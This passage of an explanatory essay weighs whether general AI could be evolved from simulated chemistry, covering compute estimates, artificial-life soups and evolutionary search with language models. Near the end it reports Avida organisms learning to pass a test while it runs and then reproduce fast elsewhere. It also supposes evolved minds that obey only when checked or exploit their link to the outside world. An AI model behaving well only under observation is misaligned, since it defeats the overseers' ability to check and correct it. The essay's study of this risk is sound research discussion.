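He arrived at about 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years. People sometimes confuse this total with Cotra's. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), for instance, gives her evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup>.

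Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the limit by assuming that sunlight on Earth produces no more computing per joule than a human does. They got a limit of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP using the energy consumed by the whole body, and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> using the brain's alone. Both are below Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup>, which would make her estimate slightly too high.

These bounds appear to cover only one year of sunlight. A human body uses about 100 watts, so if its brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the body uses one joule for every 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP. At that rate, Earth's energy budget allows 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP in one year and 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> in a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess by the same method is 2 × 10<sup>37</sup>, which is close to the one-year figure. If they did leave out the factor of a billion, their upper bounds should be 2 × 10<sup>49</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>49</sup>,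 and the limit on sunlight is no reason to lower Cotra's estimate. They published the work as an unpolished draft and warned that the conversion from energy to FLOP might be "fundamentally flawed". Published estimates for the human brain alone range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

Any calculation of this kind is also limited because it counts the operations that Earth could have performed, and simulating a physical process on a computer can take far more energy than the process itself. For example, the molecules in a cup of water move without any calculation, but a computer simulating them has to calculate their movements.

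### Where 10<sup>60</sup> comes from

The largest estimate in this debate, about 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP, comes from a blog post, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. It argues that a true upper limit should come from simulating everything, down to the molecules, because neurons have no special status in evolution. Counting what the brain does makes sense for a child's learning, which changes the brain. But evolution changes DNA, and whether a piece of DNA spreads depends on the heart, the gut and the weather as much as on the brain.

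The calculation has four inputs:

- 10<sup>28</sup> atoms in a person
- 10<sup>10</sup> people
- a factor of 10<sup>6</sup> for all other life and its surroundings
- 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, with one operation per atom per second

The first three inputs give 10<sup>44</sup> atoms, and multiplying by the time gives 10<sup>60</sup>. The post lists 10<sup>40</sup> atoms and a total of 10<sup>70</sup>, neither of which follows from its inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt corrected the total to 10<sup>60</sup> and pointed out that nothing supports the factor of 10<sup>6</sup>.

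Even 10<sup>60</sup> is much too low for a simulation of real molecules. It assumes one operation per atom per second, which is a placeholder, as the post acknowledges. Molecular simulations need about 10<sup>15</sup> steps per simulated second, so at one operation per atom per step the total would be 10<sup>75</sup>. The estimate also includes only 10<sup>44</sup> atoms, which weigh about a two-thousandth as much as the oceans, so the simulation wouldn't cover the whole Earth. These figures mainly show that nobody will repeat evolution atom by atom. The post reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that engineers may never need to, because they already have human brains to learn from.

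### What a simulated cell costs today

Cotra's anchor begins with the first neurons, which appeared after cells had been evolving for some three billion years. A programmer who starts from chemistry also needs enough computation to cover that earlier period. Current simulations of cells give an idea of how much.

The natural place to start is with the smallest cells, such as *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with only 525 genes. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes the first attempt to simulate a complete cell of this species. The modellers divided the cell's machinery into 28 modules, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and solved each one separately in one-second steps. A cluster of 128 processor cores took ten hours to simulate one cell division, about as long as the real cell takes.

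If each core does about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, simulating one bacterium at this level of detail takes about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of prokaryotes (bacteria and similar simple cells) alive today at about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Simulating that many for the roughly 10<sup>17</sup> seconds since life began would take about 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. By coincidence, this is the same as the blog post's estimate for atoms.

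Such a model could not evolve very far in any case. Its equations describe what the known genes do, so it can't predict what a mutated gene would do unless a modeller has already specified it. Biologists don't know the function of every gene even in a cell this simple.

More recent work uses JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists stripped down to 452 protein-coding genes. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes a model that tracks the rates of the cell's chemical reactions through a whole cell cycle. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) show how to build a model of the cell's complete physical structure for molecular dynamics, which computes how molecules push and pull one another from moment to moment. They describe such simulations as "on the brink" of showing all of a cell's components in motion.

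Size is still a difficulty. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a model of the same cell at half its real diameter, and so an eighth of its volume, to keep the computing manageable. The model contains 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 smaller molecules, and is coarse-grained, meaning it treats small groups of atoms as single particles.

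Duration is the bigger difficulty. The real cell, one of the simplest known, is about 400 nanometres across, so it has room for about three billion atoms. Following all of them for one second, in femtosecond steps and with only 100 operations per atom per step, would take about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, close to the amount used in the largest AI training runs of 2025. Since Bedau and colleagues made their estimate for a whole cell in 2000, modellers have greatly increased the volume they can simulate, but not the duration.

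Standard molecular dynamics also keeps chemical bonds fixed, so it can't simulate chemical reactions. A simulation of the origin of life would need to include reactions, which take more computing.

An invented chemistry avoids nearly all of this computation. Suppose a programmer replaces every prokaryote with a tiny program that executes one instruction per second. Over 10<sup>17</sup> seconds, 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> of these would execute 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> instructions. This is a trillionth of the computation the whole-cell model needs, but still millions of times the evolution anchor. The programmer can use fewer programs, but nobody knows how many microbes early evolution needed, or whether such simple programs could stand in for them.

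### From a soup to 10<sup>41</sup>

The soups described earlier need far less computing. A BFF run has 131,072 tapes. If each tape meets one partner per epoch, an epoch has 65,536 interactions of at most 8,192 steps each. Over 16,000 epochs this comes to at most 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> steps. A processor that executes a billion steps per second would finish within two and a half hours.

A step in BFF isn't exactly a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters on this scale.

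| Computation | Work (FLOP or steps) |
|---|---|
| One BFF run of 16,000 epochs | up to 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | about 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Training GPT-4 (2023), as estimated by Epoch AI | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Largest published estimate for a training run in 2025 | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Evolution anchor | 10<sup>41</sup> |

The computing used in the largest training run of 2025 would be enough for more than 50 trillion BFF runs. The first two of the five stages therefore take little computing, at least in a language that suits replicators. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> times as large as that training run. Training runs have probably grown since then, but even one a hundred times as large would still be 12 orders of magnitude smaller than the anchor.

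Ahuja and Schmidt use a similar comparison to question the whole method. By Cotra's figures, training GPT-4 took as much computing as the world's worms do in about two seconds. If FLOP were a good measure of progress towards intelligence, GPT-4 should have achieved no more than evolution does in two seconds, which is plainly wrong. Either training is vastly more efficient than evolution, or the two kinds of computing aren't comparable. In both cases, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is better evidence of how much computing it would take to repeat evolution than of how much it would take to build general AI.

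### The electricity bill

Leading AI chips do roughly 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, so 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would take about 10<sup>29</sup> joules. The world generates about 10<sup>20</sup> joules of electricity a year, so the computation would use about a billion years of world electricity, or about 25,000 years of all the solar energy Earth absorbs.

According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra's assumptions make about 10<sup>13</sup> times as much computing available after 30 years as the largest projects of 2020 had. Higher spending contributes a factor of 10<sup>6</sup>, and cheaper computing and better algorithms contribute about 10<sup>3.5</sup> each. Taken alone, the evolution anchor doesn't reach a 50% chance of transformative AI until around 2090.

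Growth so far has been faster than she expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports Epoch AI's finding that the computing behind the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, while better algorithms made it another three times as effective. If the 3.6-fold yearly growth continued, computing would increase by a factor of 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> in only 26 years. Better algorithms would shorten this further, but those gains are in training neural networks, and nobody has shown that the computing needed for simulated evolution falls at the same rate.

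Physics makes it very unlikely that the trend will continue that far. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. With Erdil's 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, a computer operating at that limit would still need between 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules for 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, or roughly 300 to 3,000 years of the world's electricity production at today's rate. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Unless the world produces vastly more energy, programmers will have to find a method that needs less computation than evolution did.

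### How much of evolution was waste?

Shulman and Bostrom think a programmer could use far less computation. They say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". The table reduces 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP by each of these amounts.

| Orders of magnitude saved | Work left (FLOP) | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10<sup>36</sup> | Two billion of the largest training runs of 2025, or 10,000 years of world electricity |
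| 10 | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20,000 such training runs, or about five weeks of world electricity |
| 25 | 10<sup>16</sup> | Ten seconds on one AI chip |

Whether this route is feasible depends on where the true figure falls between the first row and the last. The last row is hard to believe, because experimenters already use that much computing routinely. For example, the 1,000 BFF runs took up to 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> steps in total. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is more plausible if the true starting point is near the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range. From 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP, that saving would leave about as much computing as one large training run uses.

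Cotra's estimate and Shulman and Bostrom's count only nervous systems, so they already leave out the computation needed to evolve molecules. Skipping that stage doesn't lower them further, and someone who starts from chemistry has to add at least part of that computation back.

A second way to reduce the computing needed is to select for intelligence directly. Natural selection often works against intelligence, since big brains use energy and take time to mature, and learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. A programmer could filter those out, set tests that gradually get harder, and help a population that had stopped improving.

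It is unclear how much this would save. Knierim and colleagues used their knowledge of the BFF language to cut the search for replicators by a factor of 53, less than two orders of magnitude, and finding replicators is a much easier problem than evolving intelligence. For intelligence, nobody knows what the series of tests should be.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as waste. Shulman and Bostrom include the endless contest between parasites and immune systems, which uses up selection on traits unrelated to intelligence. But parasites drove much of the evolution in Tierra, so removing such contests to save computing might also remove much of what keeps evolution going.

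The third saving comes from using less computation on each test. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a programmer could judge an organism in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its brain for a lifetime. Sims tested his swimming creatures for perhaps ten seconds. If an insect lives for a month, a ten-second test would cut the computation by a factor of about 260,000. Ten seconds is enough to judge swimming, but the ability to learn shows only after an organism has had time to learn something. Shulman and Bostrom say that a test for intelligence probably has to include the development of the brain and a period of learning.

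However, Earth may have been lucky, which would push the computing estimate back up. If most planets like Earth never produce intelligence, one rerun of evolution would probably fail, and the programmer would have to run many. Erdil thought this raised the estimate by at most six orders of magnitude, and perhaps not at all. His figure relies on a particular model of how often civilisations arise, and it can't be confirmed from the dates of the fossil record.

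The second and third savings are easiest for someone who evolves only brains, with a ready-made body and a score. A programmer who starts from chemistry and relies on implicit selection loses most of them, because organisms have to live out their lives for selection to act on their survival and reproduction. The remaining option is to make the world smaller, simpler or shorter-lived than Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the smallest world that could still produce intelligence, and gave up because they couldn't tell which organisms, places or periods were dispensable. They also noticed that any answer would defeat the purpose of the estimate, which would then rest on a guess about what evolution could have done without rather than on what it actually did.

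## Starting from chemistry compared with other ways to general AI

Most ways of saving computation require the programmer to fix something in advance, such as a body, a method of copying or a test of success. Evolution can't change what the programmer has fixed, so these shortcuts may limit what can evolve later. That is the best reason to start from chemistry, even though it takes more computation.

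### What a chemistry leaves open

Heredity, bodies and goals can all evolve in a simulated chemistry. Each gene in Avida is one of 26 instructions whose meanings can't evolve. In a simulated chemistry, the molecules that read genes are made of the same parts as everything else, so mutations can change how organisms read their genes. Tiwary and colleagues' agents could not evolve a lens until the researchers added genes for bending light, but organisms that build themselves from molecules can use any property the molecules have. Their goals can also evolve without a programmer specifying them, because organisms that fail to find material or protect themselves leave no descendants.

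Goals that evolve matter most to an engineer because nobody knows which series of rewarded tasks would lead to general AI. Organisms that compete, cheat and cooperate create new problems for one another, so nobody has to think of the problems beforehand.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the Google researchers behind BFF, goes further and treats life and intelligence as almost the same thing. Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, starts from von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. To copy itself, the machine has to read instructions, follow them in a loop and act differently depending on what it reads. This is computation, so he regards DNA as literally a program. He concludes from the BFF and Z80 soups that life arises "whenever conditions permit", and that this requires little more than an environment that supports computation, some randomness and enough time.

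In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas says that selection favours intelligence just as it favours copying, because an organism in a changing environment, especially one that contains other life, benefits from predicting what will happen. Organisms that live in symbiosis also have to model one another, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, a summary of his book. Like Barricelli, he thinks that mutation mostly adjusts what already exists and that mergers produce the large advances. He compares these mergers to the first spear with a stone point, which combined a stone, a shaft and a binding into something with new uses.

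There is good evidence for the claim about life, although no replicators arose in SUBLEQ. There is much less evidence for the claim about intelligence. In one BFF run, the number of operations per interaction rose from a couple to thousands, and the amount of code per tape kept rising after the replicators took over. But the jump in operations came from copying loops, which do not predict anything. Knierim and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, later found that BFF's first replicators can form without mergers of copied pieces.

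### Goertzel's algorithmic chemistry

Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher on general AI, has made the most direct proposal to build it from a chemistry. *ActPC-Chem* (Goertzel, 2024) describes a soup of small rules that turn perceptions into actions and rewrite one another, much like Fontana's functions. Rules gain influence if they help predict what happens next or earn a reward. Goertzel expects the soup to produce new rules, and prediction errors and rewards to keep them useful.

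This differs from waiting for evolution because the programmer supplies the rewards and the learning method. It is also untested. Goertzel calls the paper exploratory and speculative, and its main example, a robot bug, is a thought experiment. He says nobody has run an algorithmic chemistry at anywhere near the scale of modern neural networks. According to RegenTribes' *Ben Goertzel*, a set of notes on one of his talks, he considers his Hyperon software ready for experiments on that scale.

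Goertzel, in *Let’s Get Chemical*, reports simulations of the origin of life at deep-sea vents. They contain two autocatalytic sets, a crude form of membrane, and useless reactions that compete for the same material. He compared runs without help to runs in which he gently steered the chemistry towards a target. The ideal form of this steering is:

new reaction rate = old rate × *h*(after) / *h*(before)

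Here *h* is the probability that the chemistry will reach the target from a given state. If the current state leads there 2% of the time and a reaction would raise this to 6%, the reaction becomes three times as fast. Goertzel estimated *h* roughly from earlier runs. He ran each condition 20 times.

| Steering | Successful runs | Average amount of membrane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.3 |
| Towards any productive autocatalytic set with a membrane | 100% | 35.9 |
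| Towards efficient membrane production | 100% | 64.1 |

The simulated chemistry could therefore reach the target with steering from someone who knew where it was. A programmer can't steer towards intelligence in this way, because no run has come close enough to it for anyone to estimate *h*.

Goertzel also tested a remedy for one of the commonest ways in which artificial worlds stall, when an early success takes over and blocks anything better. His rule penalises a set of reactions only for the part of its dominance that its usefulness doesn't justify:

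excess = max(actual share − justified share − tolerance, 0)

For example, a set with 70% of the activity, a justified share of 50% and a tolerance of 5% has an excess of 15%. In runs where the older set became less effective partway through, adding this rule raised the rate at which the newer set took over by about 35 percentage points (uncertainty range 5 to 60). But the experimenter has to define usefulness, here as membrane produced relative to resources used, which brings back much of the judgement that starting from chemistry was meant to avoid. Goertzel himself calls the link to general AI "more speculative" and first wants evidence that the chemical model works.

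Researchers may be able to steer a soup somewhat without a fitness function. In *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025) used features Fontana's soup already had to steer it, and obtained functions that add two numbers or add one to a number. Addition is a modest result, but it shows that a soup can produce something other than copying without a fitness function.

### The case for starting later

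Most of evolution on Earth had little to do with intelligence. Much of it produced cells, digestion, immunity and everything else that keeps an animal alive, none of which a machine with a power supply needs.

A programmer who starts later can also design an environment that favours intelligence. If reflexes do well enough, as they often seem to have done in Pontes and colleagues' experiments, the designer can penalise mistakes more heavily or change the signals more often. Either change would be hard to make in a chemistry, because nobody would know in advance what the organisms would sense or need. In the Z80 control, programs with built-in copying solved more of the hard polynomials, which also counts in favour of starting later.

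A programmer who starts from chemistry still has to choose the molecules, the reactions, the supply of energy and the shape of space, and the effects of these choices are harder to foresee. Hash Chemistry's method of picking cells, for example, unintentionally favoured enormous patterns. Searches such as ASAL can test many worlds automatically, but people still choose what the search rewards.

Life on Earth also suggests that some parts of an evolving system can stay fixed. The genetic code, which determines how cells translate DNA into proteins, has barely changed in billions of years, yet brains evolved. Over that time, evolution changed how genes control one another and how bodies develop. A programmer may therefore be able to supply a fixed code if organisms can build freely with it. The hand-written systems tried so far are far less expressive than proteins, so their failures don't show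 that evolution has to start from molecules.

### How much each trial teaches

Programmers who start from a later stage than chemistry can also replace evolution with training. Evolution mutates organisms and selects them by whether they reproduce, while gradient training calculates how to change every part of a system to reduce its error.

Suppose a machine has 100 on-off switches, and 50 are in the wrong position at the start. The number of trials needed to correct them depends on what we learn from each trial.

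| What each trial reveals | Method | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which switches are wrong | Correct them all | 1 |
| How many switches are wrong | Flip one at random and keep the change if it helps | about 450 on average |
| Only whether all 100 are right | Try combinations | about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> on average |

The middle row resembles evolution with a smooth path of small improvements. If *k* switches are wrong, a random flip helps with probability *k*/100, so the next improvement takes 100/*k* trials on average. Adding these up from *k* = 50 to *k* = 1 gives 450 trials. The last row resembles the Avida populations that earned a reward only for EQU, none of which evolved it.

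Gradient training is closest to the first row. For each parameter, or adjustable number, in a neural network, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The calculation works backwards through the network from the error and takes about twice as much computing as running the network once. Testing a small change to each parameter separately would take a billion runs for a network with a billion parameters. But the gradient describes only small changes, so training still takes many steps.

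Text also provides a lot to learn from. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. With 65,536 possible tokens, learning which one came next provides at most 16 bits, since 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536. A passage of 1,000 tokens provides up to 16,000 bits, though usually much less because many tokens are easy to guess.

Selection that only divides organisms into survivors and the rest provides less than one bit of information per trial. Sims kept the best fifth of his creatures, which gives at most 0.72 bits per trial, or about 22,000 bits over 30,000 trials. A language model could in principle get as much from two or three pages of text.

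This count somewhat understates what evolution can do, because sexual reproduction can combine improvements that arose in different organisms. In his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay analysed a simple model in which each gene contributes separately to fitness. Without sex, a population gains about one bit of useful information per generation. With sex, it can gain about the square root of the genome's size, or 10,000 bits for a genome of size 100 million. That is much more, but it is still the total for the whole population in each generation.

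### Where evolutionary search still wins

Gradients exist only if small changes to a system have small effects on its error. Changing one character in a program usually breaks it or does nothing, and a body's number of legs can change only in whole steps. Evolutionary search works in such cases because it needs only a score for each design. It can also keep several different designs in its population, which helps when the best final design descends from one that looked poor at first.

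Evolutionary search can even adjust large neural networks. A method called evolution strategies repeats four steps:

1. Make *N* variants of the network by adding small random changes to its parameters.
2. Test each variant and give it a score.
3. Standardise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread.
4. Move the original network towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

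In symbols, the last step is:

new parameters = old parameters + *α* × (*z*<sub>1</sub>*δ*<sub>1</sub> + … + *z<sub>N</sub>δ<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

Here *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the random change in variant *i*, *z<sub>i</sub>* is its standardised score and *α* is the learning rate. For example, if a single parameter has the value 2.0 and its two variants, 2.1 and 1.9, score 8 and 6, the standardised scores are +1 and −1, so the average in the formula is 0.1. If *α* is 0.5, the parameter becomes 2.05.

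Many researchers thought evolution could not work for large language models, since testing 1,000 variants gives only 1,000 scores to guide billions of parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report the first success in using evolution to adjust every parameter of models this large. They present the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward. If the reward is a single pass or fail for a long answer, reinforcement learning also gets at most one bit of information per attempt, so evolution is at less of a disadvantage against it than against training on text.

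*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a task that suits evolution strategies especially well, which is making a model's answer to a question agree with its separate statement about whether it knew the answer. The score depends on how the two outputs relate. This is awkward for standard training on individual examples, but evolution strategies can use any score that the experimenter can calculate.

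These experiments started from models that had already learned a lot through gradient training. They show that evolution can improve an intelligent system, which is very different from producing one from random parts.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed a compromise between hand-built AI and a full rerun of evolution in 2019. He thought that researchers who invent the parts of an intelligent system one at a time might never find them all, or work out how to combine them. He proposed AI-generating algorithms, which search for general AI automatically, and divided the work into three parts:

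- **Architectures:** search for the structure of the neural network.
- **Learning algorithms:** search for the rules by which the network learns from experience.
- **Environments:** generate the problems on which the networks learn, and keep adding new ones.

An outer search, which can use evolution, tries out structures, learning rules and environments. Within each trial a network learns, and it can use gradients to do so. Clune cited evolution on Earth as proof that such a process can produce general intelligence, but he saw no need to repeat the chemistry.

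Generated environments take the place of the missing series of tasks. POET, a system that Clune helped to develop, generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard. It sometimes moves a walker to a different course, where skills from the old one may help. Cicala and colleagues' polynomials worked best in an unexpected order, which supports letting a search arrange the tasks. But POET can vary only the terrain its programmers described. A generator for general AI would need far more varied problems, and a way to tell an interesting new problem from a pointless one.

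Most progress since 2019 has come from researchers who designed a network architecture and a training method by hand and applied them to enormous amounts of human writing. This weakens Clune's argument that designing AI by hand would be too slow, but it does not show that his approach fails, since nobody has given it comparable resources.

### Language models that propose mutations

A language model can also replace random mutation. It reads a program and suggests a change, a test measures the result, and the better programs become parents. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) explains that most random changes produce broken programs, so a model's knowledge of working code can speed up the search by orders of magnitude.

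AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this to problems where a computer can check the answers. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the new versions, and the best go into a database that the models draw on for later proposals. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. It has also succeeded at scheduling and computer chip design.

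The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, evolves a program that writes programs. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent proposes changes to its own code, and the system tests the new version and stores it in an archive if it still works. Any stored version can become a parent, so a mediocre one may lead to a better one. The agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model never changed.

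*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the method beyond coding. Getting better at writing code may also make an agent better at rewriting itself, but getting better at a task like judging essays may not. A hyperagent is therefore a single program that contains both the part that performs the task and the part that proposes changes, and it can edit both. This resembles the heredity that Barricelli wanted, in which the way organisms vary can itself evolve.

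Digital Red Queen comes closest to artificial life. Its first author, Akarsh Kumar, also led the work on ASAL. The paper uses Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. The aim is to keep running while making the other warriors crash. Warriors can overwrite one another, copy themselves or search the memory for enemies.

The system starts with one warrior and evolves a second to beat it. The third has to beat both, and so on. Within each round, the system sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each category, so it can explore one style of fighting without losing the others.

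Together, the warriors evolved in single rounds defeated or matched 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but any one of them alone defeated only about 28%. Over many rounds, the evolved warriors became better against human-written warriors they had not faced before. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare to convergent evolution.

This is better evidence for the value of changing opponents than for open-ended evolution. A warrior added to ten earlier ones makes up one eleventh of the opposition, but one added after 100 rounds makes up less than 1%. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the problem therefore changes less each round. The runs may also converge partly because they all get their ideas from the same language model.

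All these systems use language models that learned from code and explanations people wrote, and Digital Red Queen also gave its model a short manual and an example warrior. Their searches can go beyond what people knew, as AlphaEvolve's did with matrix multiplication, but they start with much of the knowledge that a simulated chemistry would have to evolve. This isn't a problem for engineering, but it means these successes are almost no evidence of whether intelligence would evolve from molecules.

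### Who is betting on chemistry?

As of late 2026, trained systems can write and test software for hours at a time and solve mathematics problems that professionals find hard. People disagree about whether any of these systems counts as general AI. No organism that has evolved in an artificial world can do anything comparable.

No major AI laboratory has announced a plan to reach general AI through simulated chemistry. Google comes closest, because Agüera y Arcas founded a research group there called Paradigms of Intelligence. The Berkman Klein Center's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* lists artificial life among the group's subjects, along with neural computing and several others, and describes the work as fundamental research. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) also looks to the biological route from chemistry to cognition, but engineers can borrow ideas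 from biology without simulating its history.

Forecasters have not treated the route as likely either. Cotra used the evolution anchor to estimate how much computation training might need, not to predict that anyone would rerun evolution. Even Goertzel plans to take a different route. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he sees "the seeds of a workable approach to building AGI" in agents that combine language models with stores of structured knowledge.

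### Recognising and directing an evolved mind

If a simulated chemistry did produce intelligence, it might be hard to recognise. Channon could not understand most of the later agents even in Geb's small world. An intelligent organism in an invented chemistry might have no fixed body or familiar needs, and it might take a million simulation steps to form a thought. Observers could still look for flexible behaviour in a changing environment, as Bedau and colleagues suggest, but they would need to know which changes mattered to the organism.

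Communicating with evolved organisms would be harder than with a language model, which learned from human text and answers in human language. The organisms might have their own language, but its words would refer to things in their world. The experimenters could begin with numbers or simple patterns and offer material in exchange for correct replies. Unlike anyone trying to talk to aliens, they could also pause the simulation, copy it, and run it again with a different message. They could inspect every molecule, but that alone would not reveal what an organism meant.

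Directing such a mind is the hardest part. Evolution favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, and doing useful work for people helps only if people reward it. Organisms can also evolve to evade the people who select them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues, 2020) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it, so they passed and then reproduced quickly in the main world. Certain tasks sped up their reproduction, and when he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, which let some of them pass.

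Those organisms had no plan to deceive anyone. Removing the mutants that failed the test left the ones that passed it, for whatever reason. Selecting for obedience in a similar way could produce organisms that obey only when somebody is checking, and an intelligent organism would have many more ways to tell when that was.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe a general tension between control and creativity. A search that can invent things nobody imagined can also produce unforeseen dangers, and restricting it to prevent them may also prevent the inventions. The problem is especially severe for a simulated chemistry, because a large part of the reason for using one is to let goals evolve freely.

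Keeping the organisms inside the simulation would help. Kumar and colleagues recommend Core War for studying competition between programs partly because the programs can't run outside a simulated machine. But to use an evolved mind as general AI, people would have to give it information about the outside world and act on some of its answers, and a capable mind could use that connection for its own purposes.

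### What people would owe to it

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference what they are made of or how they came to exist. On this view, an evolved program that can suffer as an animal does has the same claim to protection as the animal.

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can suffer. Some think the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, while others think it requires a living body or particular physical processes. Agüera y Arcas holds that the brain is literally a computer, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). This view makes a conscious program easier to accept, but it doesn't prove that one is possible, because the brain's consciousness could still depend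 on something other than computation.

An evolved mind would provide better evidence of sentience than a language model in one respect. A language model can describe pain convincingly because it has read many descriptions of it, a problem the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem. Organisms that evolved without human text could not be imitating people, so their behavior would be harder to dismiss if they protected injured parts, gave up food to avoid damage and eventually asked questions about their own experience.

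The moral problem could arise long before general AI. Geb has room for only a few hundred agents at a time, so nearly all of the hundreds of millions born in a typical run die in it. Nobody has good reason to think Geb's agents suffer. But a simulation on the scale of the evolution anchor would contain about 10<sup>21</sup> animals at any time, and many of them could be hungry, injured or dying. If even a tiny fraction of these animals can suffer, their total suffering could exceed that of all people alive today.

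Experimenters could reduce the harm by saving organisms instead of deleting them, or by stopping a run when signs of suffering appear. With a fitness function, they could also give less successful organisms fewer offspring and otherwise leave them alone. Implicit selection is harder to make humane because it works through shortage and destruction. An experimenter who protected every organism from both would also remove most of the selection.
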